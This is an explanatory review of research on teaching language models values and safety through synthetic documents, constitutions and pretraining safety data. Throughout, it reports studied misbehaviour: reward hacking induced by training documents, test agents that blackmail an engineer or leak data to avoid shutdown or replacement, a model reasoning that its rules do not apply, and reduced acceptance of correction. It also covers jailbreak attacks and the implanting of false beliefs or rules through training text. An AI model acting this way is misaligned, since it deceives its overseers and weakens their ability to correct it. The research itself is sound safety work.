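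RL weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In a 26-billion-parameter model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34% over a control after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8% after RL in which the model answered without reasoning first. Versions that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew. Like OpenAI's model, they retained what they had learned from the documents but relied on it less in their decisions. Most of these results come from single runs on one simple task, and Baines and colleagues expect that companies have better methods than the public ones used in the study.

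Documents have also had mixed success against misalignment that begins in post-training. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in RL by exploiting flaws in the grading. Models that learned to do this became more misaligned in general. The researchers used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being aligned, hoping that the hacking would then not lead to other misaligned behavior. The model held this belief even under hostile questioning, but still became more broadly misaligned. An instruction during RL that presented the hacking as acceptable did prevent the broader misalignment, which suggests that context during training can matter more than a belief learned from earlier text.

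*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), by several of the original researchers, takes a different approach to the same problem. According to co-author Young, the team midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AIs that are misaligned only in a quarantine mode, which a newly invented token switches on. This let the team control where misalignment from later training would appear. O'Brien called the results modestly positive and said the method was not ready for production use.

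### Text about users instead of AIs

The same mechanism may apply to other subjects that a model learns about in pretraining. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about people who use AI assistants. They wrote matched versions of each document, keeping the task, setting and genre the same and changing only the users' main motive, such as helping others or exploiting them. They trained three copies of the model on each version. Their documents were more closely matched than those in the experiments on text about AI.

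Models trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other models. In a game where a player can send money to a partner, who may return some of it, the models trained on these documents sent an average of $0.08 out of $10 to a person with a record of keeping the money. They sent $7.19 to a random device with the same record, so the documents had made them distrustful of people, not just cautious with money.

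The models' stated beliefs shifted even when the documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training tokens. When Kumar and colleagues instead trained the model on the misaligned-AI documents from Tice and colleagues, its beliefs and behavior changed differently, so the results don't come from a general effect of training on text about bad conduct. The main findings also held in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, with some differences in the games. These experiments are strong evidence that descriptive text can change behavior. But Kumar and colleagues started with models that were already post-trained and tested them right after training on the new documents, so the experiments don't measure how much of the change would remain after later post-training, which weakened the effect in OpenAI's test.

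## Documents that describe the intended character, read before examples of it

Some developers write down how their models should behave, in a document that OpenAI calls a model spec and Anthropic calls a constitution. They can generate thousands of articles and stories that discuss this document, train the model on them, and then fine-tune it on examples of the behavior. The articles and stories describe the particular character that the developer wants the model to play, whereas most of the text that Tice and colleagues used described AI systems in general.

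### Stating a trait without demonstrating it

A fine-tuning example demonstrates the reply a developer wants, whereas a news article reporting that Claude never flatters its users only describes the behavior. To act on the article, the model must apply the claim to itself in a conversation that doesn't mention the article. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. It would also let an attacker plant a rule by stating it in ordinary prose in training documents.

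The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning. A developer writes a description of a world in which certain claims are true, and a language model uses it to generate a varied set of documents. The model first chooses document types, such as textbooks or podcasts, then drafts and revises each document. The developer then trains the target model on these documents with the same next-token loss as in pretraining.

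*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, January 2025) reports a preliminary test of whether documents that discuss a behavior, without giving examples of it, change how a model behaves. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Claude never reward hacks and another in which it always does so when it can. They trained base models for three epochs on either 92.3 million tokens of the first set or 149.9 million of the second, then gave them tasks designed to elicit corner-cutting.

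In the largest model, the reward hacking rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents that predicted reward hacking, and fell to 3.5% after training on the other set. A base version of Claude Haiku showed a similar pattern, though in each of two smaller models, one of the sets had no effect. Most of the change came within the first 59 million tokens, before the first epoch of either set ended, so the second and third epochs probably added little.

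Later training removed much of the effect. After realistic post-training, the models no longer tampered with coding tests more than the baseline did, and in all but one version they were no more deceptive. Subtler changes, such as giving political answers that suited the user, sometimes survived, and did so more often after RL than after SFT, perhaps because SFT trains on text the model didn't write while RL reinforces what it already writes. The researchers ran the two stages separately and expect a full pipeline to remove more of the effect.

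The documents could still affect a model's behavior later, even if the rate is low after post-training. In another experiment, SFT first suppressed reward-seeking reasoning in all the models. The researchers then ran RL that rewarded hacking, and the models that had earlier trained on the documents predicting reward hacking showed much more of this reasoning than the others.

### The same cheese examples, two different values

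Several motives can explain the same behavior, so examples can leave the intended motive unclear, a weakness that documents might repair. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this ambiguity with fine-tuning chats in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Those preferences are consistent with a liking for affordable things or American things, or with no wider value at all.

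The researchers wrote two specs that gave the same cheese preferences different reasons, one based on affordability and one on American culture. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model, each on documents about one spec, then fine-tuned both on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect, so the chats helped bring out the values the documents described. Baines and colleagues later used the same design for their dispatchers.

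Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. In the test, a model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgment, drawing partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data was single-turn chat, with no tools and no threat of replacement.

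| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misalignment rate | Qwen3-32B: misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparison rate | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

These results are averages over four training runs, which makes them more reliable than most results on text about AI. They show that adding documents helped, but not that the documents had to come first, because the comparison was with fine-tuning alone. The spec also directly addressed self-preservation, the motive the test was designed to provoke. The later stage was supervised fine-tuning, so the results are compatible with OpenAI's finding that documents about AI made no significant difference in agent tests after RL.

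### How many examples the documents replace

To measure how much fine-tuning data the documents could replace, Li and colleagues held the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. Models trained on the documents did better at every amount of fine-tuning data. Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many examples to get the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many when the examples had no written reasoning and 10 times as many when they did.

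A 40-fold reduction in examples means that 2,000 could have the same effect as 80,000. This comparison doesn't count the documents themselves, and because their quantity never changed, the curve doesn't show how many a developer should generate. The advantage also disappeared for Qwen3-32B at the largest numbers of examples with reasoning, where both methods brought misalignment close to zero. Either enough examples can replace the documents, or the test had become too easy to reveal a remaining difference. Each point on these curves comes from a single training run.

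The examples may have drawbacks that a misalignment rate doesn't measure. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes the training data for Qwen3-32B as reasoning and answers written by Claude Opus, and warns that training on another model's reasoning can damage a model's abilities.

### How many documents, and what they contain

Baines and colleagues varied the quantity of charter documents, then fine-tuned their dispatcher models on assignments that fit both following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew. The table shows how often the models followed the charter when it called for a crew other than the cheapest. The figures in parentheses are for control models trained on ordinary text instead of charter documents.

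| Tokens of charter documents | 12-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model | 110-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18% (21%) | – | – |
| 5 million | 39% (29%) | 48% (40%) | – |
| 19 million | 49% (18%) | 46% (32%) | – |
| 50 million | 65% (22%) | 62% (26%) | – |
| 190 million | – | 75% (43%) | 90% (37%) |
| 1 billion | – | – | 89% |

The effect grew with the number of document tokens and then leveled off, with no change in the largest model between 190 million and a billion. Small differences mean little, because the control models' rates fluctuated by as much as 17 points. More documents also gave almost no protection against the 164 conflicting examples. A billion tokens raised the largest model's rate of following the charter only from 13% to 17%.

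The documents' content mattered more. About half of them demonstrated the behavior through worked examples of an AI applying the charter. When Baines and colleagues replaced those with the same amount of pure description, the 12-billion-parameter model followed the charter 37% of the time instead of 65%. The control followed it 22% of the time, so description alone produced about a third of the gain. This agrees with the modest changes that Hu, Wright and colleagues got from documents without demonstrations.

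Developers hope that documents will also cover situations that the fine-tuning examples miss. Baines and colleagues tested this by leaving two of the charter's seven rules out of the examples. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for the control. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the figures were 37% and 26%. In a second experiment, they wrote documents about a fictional version of the Python programming language. Fine-tuning on code that used only some of the language's rules made the models less likely to follow the other rules they had learned from the documents.

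### What makes an implanted belief hold

A model has to treat a claim as true before it can act on it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measured how deeply training documents can implant a false claim, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. The study tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, defended it when challenged, and represented it internally as it does true statements. The standard recipe trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model on 40,000 documents per claim, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

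Most plausible falsehoods persisted when the models were told directly to doubt them and when they debated another model. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, were much easier to undo. These models had already been through post-training, so documents evidently don't have to come before chat training to implant a fact. Slocum and colleagues tested only facts, so their results don't show whether documents must come before examples to change a model's values.

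They also changed the documents one feature at a time:

- **Content:** Revising poor documents so that they agreed with the invented world, and stated its claims more directly, helped substantially. Making them look more realistic helped much less, and attributing them to famous institutions made no clear difference.
- **Count:** Belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. Implausible claims kept benefiting from more.
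- **Variety:** With the total fixed at 40,000, using more distinct prompts to generate the documents barely changed answers to direct questions. It greatly improved the model's use of the fact in indirectly related problems.
- **Repetition:** With the number of training steps fixed, fewer documents repeated for more epochs worked about as well for plausible facts. For one implausible claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when 2,000 documents replaced 40,000, which meant about 20 passes over each.

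The variety result resembles the biography experiments, in which one fixed text produced recall but little usable knowledge. A developer who tested only direct questions could conclude that paraphrases of a spec were enough, and not notice that the model fails to apply the spec. The repetition result suggests a way to save money on claims that are already plausible to the model. "An AI should be honest" may be such a claim, but this study did not test any values.

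### Traces of narrow training

Training a model on thousands of documents about one subject can change its activations even when it processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran unrelated web text through models before and after narrow fine-tuning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The average difference over the first few tokens indicated the training subject. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, this difference translated into words such as "culinary."

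The researchers gave these clues to an AI agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on, which for 20 of them was synthetic documents. The agent identified the general subject in 91% of cases using five questions to the models, while an agent without the clues managed 39% using fifty. The traces were still readable when the models were compared with the base model from before chat training, so a small amount of late, narrow training stood out against all the earlier post-training.

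Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. If every document concerns cakes, the model can lower its loss by always favoring text about cakes, even where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues saw the same thing in behavior. Models trained without ordinary text tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

Lowering the documents' share of the training data largely fixed this. Adding one ordinary web page for every ten documents reduced the traces substantially, and with equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Using fewer documents also helped. Both remedies weakened the implanted belief, severely in one small Llama model and only slightly in the others that received mixed data. A developer who mixes safety documents into ordinary text may therefore need more of the documents to get the same effect.

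### Training Claude on documents about its constitution

Anthropic uses this method on its own products. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, write that the document has "a crucial role in our training process." Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that it is over 35,000 tokens long. Before Anthropic published the constitution, a user persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long account of its values from memory.

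In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured both how well models recalled a constitution and whether they followed it. They trained base models on documents about the constitution, then on general chat data, and tested whether the models would blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. A collection of over 300 million tokens cut the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount they tried. A version that put more emphasis on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate from 65% to 19%. Models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, although the smaller collections differed somewhat in content from the larger ones.

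That is at least 60 times the amount of training data at which Slocum and colleagues' models usually began to accept a false fact. A constitution contains far more than one fact, and resisting blackmail requires the model to apply the constitution to a situation it never mentions.

Kutasov and colleagues found that documents taught the constitution's content better than the same material in question-and-answer form. They suspect that chat data can teach the assistant to make things up confidently. Slocum and colleagues found no such gap in teaching false facts when the training loss covered the user's messages as well as the replies. Part of the documents' advantage may therefore come from which tokens the model learns to predict.

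Chat examples can work with far less data when they contain good reasoning. In three tests that included blackmail, the average misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15% after training on 30 million tokens of Claude declining similar temptations. Examples with fuller ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and 3 million tokens of Claude advising users who faced dilemmas themselves lowered it to about 1%. These experiments started from a finished chat model, so a direct comparison with the document results would be unfair, but they are a good reason to doubt that teaching values with documents takes the least data.

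The documents' benefits lasted through RL in environments that reward harmless behavior. This is encouraging, but the test was mild because the constitution also encourages that behavior. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### Rules, reasons and rewards that contradict them

If documents work by giving models motives, a spec that explains its rules should do better than one that only lists them. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five rules. One listed only the rules, one added reasons, and one added subrules to match the length of the spec with reasons. Both additions lowered misalignment, but reasons were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with reasons and to 12% with subrules.

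Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that giving reasons for the rules made little difference once RL rewarded breaking them. They taught a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model a constitution through documents, examples and RL, then rewarded it either for answering harmful requests disguised in a certain way or for cheating on coding tasks. The constitution training delayed the harmful answers, but by the end the model gave them nearly as often as a model without a constitution. It also learned to cheat. Continuing to reward the model for following the constitution on other prompts further slowed the rise in harmful answers but did not reduce cheating.

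The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Li and colleagues gave each rule its own explanation and tested models without such rewards. The second study justified all the other rules by American interests, which is a strange basis for honesty. The model that broke its constitution still retained the rules, like the dispatchers that quoted the charter and then hired the cheapest crew. Before nearly all of its harmful answers, it argued that its rules did not apply, while the model without a constitution did so about a third of the time.

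## When in pretraining to introduce safety data

Developers usually train a model on documents about its intended character after pretraining, when the model has already learned most of what it knows. They can also add safety text much earlier, even in the first batch, but far more training then follows that could overwrite what the model learned from it.

### Feedback throughout pretraining or only at the end

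Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, and tried to teach them to avoid offensive language, to avoid revealing personal information, or to follow a style guide for Python code. Although the title refers to human preferences, automatic scorers, not people, rated each sentence or line of code.

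The most reliable method, conditional training, put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of each sentence according to its score. The model still learned from the bad sentences, but as examples of what follows the bad marker. The researchers then generated text by prompting the model with the good marker. This lowered the average toxicity score, a classifier's estimate of the probability that a text is toxic, from 0.0141 to 0.0011.

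One experiment tested timing by taking ordinary models 50% or 90% of the way through the data and using feedback only for the rest. On personal information, where a lower score is better, conditional training scored 0.0013 when used throughout, 0.0018 when used for the last half, and 0.0023 when used for the last tenth. The model trained with feedback throughout was also harder to attack. It took ten rounds of automated attacks to worsen its score to the level that a late-trained model reached after one.

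However, a model given feedback throughout training gets ten times as much as one given feedback only in the last tenth, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of amount. Korbak and colleagues themselves conclude that alignment depends closely on the amount of feedback. They also cite good results from Google's PaLM 2, which had markers on only a fraction of its pretraining data, so a developer may not need to mark everything.

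### Rewritten web pages, refusals and harm tags

A marker labels bad text but doesn't show the model what to do instead. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, turned harmful web pages into new safety text. They used a classifier to find the pages and then changed them in several ways:

- **Rewriting with context:** A language model rewrote harmful pages to keep the useful facts but explain why acting on them would be dangerous.
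- **Refusal dialogues:** The most harmful pages became conversations in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines, briefly explains why and sometimes offers a safe alternative.
- **Moral education:** *Safety Pretraining* also presents ethical lessons drawn from this material in the form of educational web pages.
- **Harm tags:** The researchers inserted a special tag into harmful pages, with a 5% chance at each token position, so a 200-token passage would contain about ten.

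The tags are useful only if the developer checks for them while the model is writing. An algorithm called SafeBeam does this by keeping ten possible continuations of a reply and discarding the half most likely to produce the tag next. In the experiments that follow, ordinary decoding doesn't check for the tag and picks each token at random from the ten most probable.

### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens

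Sam and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *Safety Pretraining*, reused its data in their 600-billion-token experiment on timing. Each model trained only on web text rated safe until a chosen point, after which the mixture included the rewritten pages and refusals. In one set of runs, it also included the harm tags. Another model trained only on safe text throughout, which amounts to filtering out all the harmful pages.

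The researchers tested the models after pretraining, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after one epoch of training on grade-school math. They also ran GCG for 500 steps against each model to find text that would make it begin its reply with "Sure." The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | Tag-guided decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
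| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After math fine-tuning | 20%, with 0% also doing well | 0% |
| Optimized attack strings | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The timing of safety data made the clearest difference after the models were fine-tuned on math. Testing only the instruction-tuned models would have given a developer less reason to introduce safety data before 60% of the way through pretraining. With ordinary decoding, the base model trained without safety text completed harmful prompts most often, so even a late start was better than filtering alone.

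Introducing safety data earlier did not increase over-refusal much. Models that started earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests under ordinary decoding. With tag-guided decoding they refused these requests slightly more often, but their replies were more helpful when they did answer. Sam and colleagues suggest that these models had better learned the connection between the tag and harmful text, so SafeBeam had better continuations to choose from.

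The models' activations support this explanation. The researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish safe web pages from harmful ones using the activations in a model's last layer, with 500 pages of each kind per probe. An earlier start made the two kinds only slightly easier to separate without tags, but the effect was larger with tags, and starting at 0% then gave the best separation. However, a model can represent harm clearly and still comply with a harmful request, and the model that started at 0% was not the safest with ordinary decoding.

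The first version of the paper, from January 2026, concluded that earlier interventions generally produce more robust models. The revised version says that the best starting point depends on the decoding method. The revised conclusion fits the results better, but the decoding method doesn't fully explain them, since optimized attack strings reversed the advantage of a 0% start even with tag-guided decoding. Each pretraining run took about 5,000 GPU-hours, and the published error bands cover only repeated sampling from finished models. Small differences between starting points could therefore come from chance variation between pretraining runs.

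### How much of the effect is quantity

Models that started earlier also trained on more safety data. Sam and colleagues reply that safety did not rise steadily with quantity. This holds for ordinary decoding, where the model that started 20% of the way through pretraining did better than the one that started at the beginning, despite training on a fifth less of the safety mixture.

The reply is weaker for tag-guided decoding. The model trained on the most tagged text was the safest on harmful prompts without an attack string, and it also gave the best separation in the probe tests. The amount of tagged text and its timing explain both results equally well.

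Delaying the safety data also adds a period of training on safe text alone. Sam and colleagues think this may help, because the safety text that follows could have a more lasting effect on a model that has already learned general knowledge. To test this, a developer would need to give two models the same safety text but start only one of them with a period of safe text alone.

All three models with safety data kept training on it until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore compares longer and shorter periods of training on safety data that end at the same point. It can't show whether early safety text would still have an effect if the later text contained none.

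### The same reflections, early or late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) controlled the quantity much more tightly. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles, then had a language model write short reflections on pretraining documents in the voice of an assistant with those values. Each reflection appears partway through a document, responds only to the text before it and cites any relevant articles. The marker that introduces each reflection also introduces the assistant's replies in post-training.

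The reflections average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training data. About 10% of documents have one. By token count, half of these are documents that a classifier rated harmful and half are a random sample of the rest. The classifier often overestimated harm. When a stronger model rechecked 975 documents from the most severe category, it judged 61% to be benign.

The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. They included the reflections throughout pretraining for one model, and included the same reflections only in midtraining for another. The second model's midtraining repeated the documents to give the reflections context, but the loss covered only the reflections, so both models were trained to predict the same tokens. The researchers then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with replies written to express the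 constitution's values.

Early reflections had a much larger effect on the models' choices. In a four-option test of whether a model picks the action that fits the constitution, the early model scored 66.7% and a model without reflections scored 55.2%. Late reflections barely improved the score. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the early model's misalignment rate was 18 points lower than the rate for the model without reflections and 19 points lower than the late model's.

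Early and late reflections both lowered the success rate of attacks meant to elicit harmful replies, and the late ones worked at least as well. The researchers tested the models on eight sets of harmful requests, including role-play prompts and optimized attack strings. For most sets, they counted an attack as successful if any of five replies was harmful. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to reflections strengthens the refusals that the model learns in post-training.

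The early model did worse than the model without reflections in one category of dilemma, which tests whether an AI resists human attempts to change its behavior or goals. A constitution can make a model more honest and less inclined to seek power without making it more willing to accept correction.

The comparison matched the number of tokens but not the learning rate. Nearly 90% of the early reflections came while the rate was at its peak, whereas all the late ones came while it fell to zero. The late model also took about 73,000 steps over its final stage instead of the usual 25,000, because each sequence held only one document. Too few steps therefore can't explain its weaker results, but the smaller updates from a lower learning rate might. Minder and colleagues also used only one random seed, so they can't rule out chance differences between training runs.

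On the dilemmas, early reflections beat late ones by about 4 points in the smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and by about 19 points in the larger one. Two sizes don't establish a trend, though the result is encouraging for developers of large models. The models were too weak to answer the questions normally. On the constitution test, they picked the first option about 95% of the time regardless of its content. The researchers corrected for this by rotating the options and comparing the probabilities of the answers, so the results measure a model's preferences rather than what it would do in a conversation.

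### An advantage that appears only after post-training

The early model's values were hard to detect at the end of pretraining. It scored 52.1% on the constitution test, compared with 49.3% for the model without reflections, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points and grew to 18 only after supervised fine-tuning. The two stages used different prompts, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the gaps between models are informative.

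The advantage on the dilemmas also depended on the fine-tuning data. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same prompts with ordinary replies instead of replies written to match the constitution. They argue that post-training must connect the assistant to the character that the model learned in pretraining. In another test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early model still cited that article 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the model without reflections never cited it.

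This may explain why Tice and colleagues, who added stories and articles about AI at different points in training, found little benefit from including them throughout. Their post-training used general data not written to match those documents. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, including their questions and their synthetic text.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar hidden advantage in an experiment unrelated to safety. It compares pairs of models trained on web text, then on music data, and then on general instructions. The models in each pair differed only in whether the first stage also included some music data. They predicted music about equally well after the second stage, but often differed substantially after the third, and the model with early exposure had usually retained more.

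### Which effects survive harmless fine-tuning

Minder and colleagues tested retention by training their finished models on 60,000 examples of chemistry education. Every model got worse on the constitution test and the dilemmas, but those with early reflections still scored higher than the others. Refusals weakened much more, as direct harmful requests succeeded 20% to 60% of the time, up from about 2%, and early reflections gave no clear protection.

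That conflicts with the math fine-tuning results from Sam and colleagues, in which earlier starts preserved safety better. The content of the safety text may explain the conflict, since Sam and colleagues included refusal dialogues in pretraining, whereas most of the reflections comment on a document without refusing anything. The two experiments also used different fine-tuning data, and the reflections made up a much smaller share of the training data than the safety mixture did.

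A simpler remedy was to replay 3,000 safety examples from post-training by adding them to the chemistry data. This brought the success rate of direct requests back to about 2% for every model and restored most of the lost scores on the other tests. A developer who controls later fine-tuning may protect refusals better by replaying a few thousand examples than by changing when safety text first appears.

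The difference between refusals and values also appeared when the researchers removed the direction in the models' activations most closely associated with refusal. This left all the models vulnerable to harmful requests, but the early models still did best on the constitution test and the dilemmas.

### Keeping harmful text or filtering it out

Developers who start safety training early must still decide what to do with harmful pages in the pretraining data. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), by Kenneth Li and others, found that keeping some toxic text, rather than filtering it all out, can make a model's toxicity easier to remove later. Sam and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that a model with no understanding of harmful content may comply with harmful requests more readily.

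Their filtered model fits this account, since it was the least safe base model with ordinary decoding. But it also lacked the refusals and rewritten pages that the other models had, so the result doesn't show that removing harmful text made it less safe. Korbak and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, because their conditional training kept the bad text and only added markers. Conditional training reduced toxicity more than filtering did. Filtering worked better for code style, but it reduced general ability the most on that task and on personal information.

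A smaller experiment by Minder and colleagues offers some further support for keeping harmful text. They trained a model on reflections about harmful documents but left the documents out of the loss. It scored about the same on the constitution test as a model trained without reflections. This evidence is weak because even the best models of that size scored only 37%, where guessing would give 25%.

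The case for filtering is stronger for dangerous knowledge than for toxicity, because a model needs very little specialized knowledge to insult someone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and others, reports that filtering text related to biological threats from pretraining gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Anyone can fine-tune such models, so refusals may be easy to remove, but it is harder to teach a model knowledge it never learned.

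Filtering is less effective when a model can work out a dangerous fact from harmless ones. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an invented medical world where drugs cause good or bad outcomes. A statement such as "drug B leads to heart failure" counted as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects, but answering a request for a drug that causes heart failure counted as harmful. The researchers trained 135-million-parameter models from scratch and taught them to refuse such requests.

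Removing every statement that went from a bad outcome to its cause still left the model able to give harmful answers. When the researchers wrote the opening of the reply, the model completed it with a harmful answer 30.6% of the time, rising to 43.2% after benign fine-tuning. Rewriting the harmful statements as warnings led to higher rates, 43.0% before fine-tuning and 62.0% after. Removing every mention of a bad outcome brought both rates close to zero but lowered accuracy on safe questions from 73% to 54%.

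The invented world is far simpler than the web, and reversing a drug and its effect is easy. Real weapons knowledge may require many facts that are hard to combine, which would make filtering it more effective. The warnings also followed a simple template, so their poor results may not apply to the more detailed rewriting in *Safety Pretraining*.

### A safety label every hundred words

Li and colleagues propose teaching models to check their own text instead. Their method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, divides each pretraining document into segments of up to about 100 words and adds a "Safe" or "Unsafe" label after each one. Unsafe labels include a category of harm and come with an end-of-text marker, which teaches the model to stop writing. In post-training, the same kind of label follows the user's prompt and each segment of the reply.

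In the medical world, adding these labels to the filtered data cut the rate of harmful answers to 7.6% with a prewritten opening and 2.2% after benign fine-tuning. Accuracy on safe questions was 75%. Each label is a judgment of the text just before it, so the model can use the labels with ordinary decoding. The harm tags in *Safety Pretraining*, by contrast, appear at random positions and can come before the harmful passage.

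The researchers then pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared a model trained with the labels in both pretraining and post-training to one trained with them only in post-training. The first model flagged 91% of unsafe replies, compared with 80% for the second, but raised slightly more false alarms. The first model was also more likely to keep checking its text under attack.

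Both models stayed safe after benign fine-tuning on math problems, so post-training alone was enough for that test. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model that had learned the checking habit only in post-training soon lost it, while the model that had learned it in both pretraining and post-training kept it longer.

These fine-tuning results depended on two measures that a developer would have to take. Li and colleagues mixed about 30 of the original post-training examples into the new data, and started each reply with the marker that begins a safety label. Without these measures, the attack success rate for the model with labels in both stages was 20.75% instead of 0% after benign fine-tuning, and 79.5% instead of 7% after harmful fine-tuning. The method is therefore much better suited to a company that controls access to its model than to one that releases the weights.

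Li and colleagues only compared pretraining with labels throughout to pretraining without them, so the experiment doesn't show whether the labels have to appear from the first token. They found that larger models learned to recognize unsafe text better from post-training alone, which narrowed the gap between models pretrained with and without labels. They suggest that labeling only a later portion of the pretraining data might preserve much of the benefit at a lower cost.

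## Safety text as the last thing read before fine-tuning

Adding safety text only at the end of pretraining is relatively cheap, because a developer can start from an existing checkpoint instead of paying for a new run. But the usual tests may not show whether it worked. Developers often compare models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Lu and colleagues found a benefit that appeared only in the next stage. In experiments on music, chemistry and other subjects, however, starting early seems to work better.

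### Six endings for the same checkpoint

Lu and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had trained on about 49 billion tokens and made six copies of it. Each copy then trained on a final window of 500 million tokens from a single source:

- **Web text:** educational web pages.
- **Filtered web text:** pages that a different quality filter had selected.
- **Normative text:** material on how AI systems should behave, including OpenAI's model spec, discussions of alignment and surveys of people's values.
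- **Safety text:** harmful requests, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.
- **Math text:** web pages about mathematics.
- **Synthetic educational text:** textbook-style writing by a language model.

All six copies went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of them refusals, and then the same direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers that mostly rewarded helpfulness. Because every copy learned to refuse from the same examples, any difference in how many refusals remained after DPO should come from the final window. The researchers repeated the fine-tuning and tests with three random seeds, but not the final window, so the error bars don't show how much results would vary if the same window were run again.

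### A difference that appears during preference optimization

After SFT, the model with the web window refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the model with the safety window refused 88.2%, averaged over three sets of prompts. Their scores on instruction following and general ability were also within about a point of each other.

DPO then lowered the refusal rates to about 57% and 64%. The table shows the erosion in percentage points.

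| Harmful requests | Web window | Safety window | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

Both models lost many of their refusals, so the safety window slowed the loss but did not prevent it. About two-thirds of the average difference comes from XSTest, the smallest of the three sets, with 200 prompts. Nearly a fifth of the BeaverTails prompts also appeared in the sources of the safety text, and these figures exclude them.

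The safety model also lost less refusal in reinforcement learning (RL). When Lu and colleagues trained both models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the web model lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety model lost 6.1. On a second task, combining numbers to reach a target, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points. Both models reached about 59% accuracy on the first task, so the safety model didn't keep its refusals by learning less from RL. In DPO, too, the parameters of both models moved by about the same amount. The researchers looked for an explanation in the models' activations and did not find one.

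The final window made less difference when the later training was gentler. With a smaller set of preferences from human voters, the models' refusal rates fell by 9.1 and 6.8 points and ended only about a point apart. With a lower learning rate in DPO, the safety model's rate again fell less, but both models ended at similar rates.

A model with no final window lost 37.8 points in the original DPO. Training on another 500 million tokens of ordinary web text reduced that loss by 5.6 points, and using safety text instead reduced it by a further 8.2.

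### Which texts protected refusals

The normative text about good conduct gave no consistent protection, and neither did the filtered web text or the math text. The normative text contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so the safety text is unlikely to have worked just by repeating phrases such as "I cannot."

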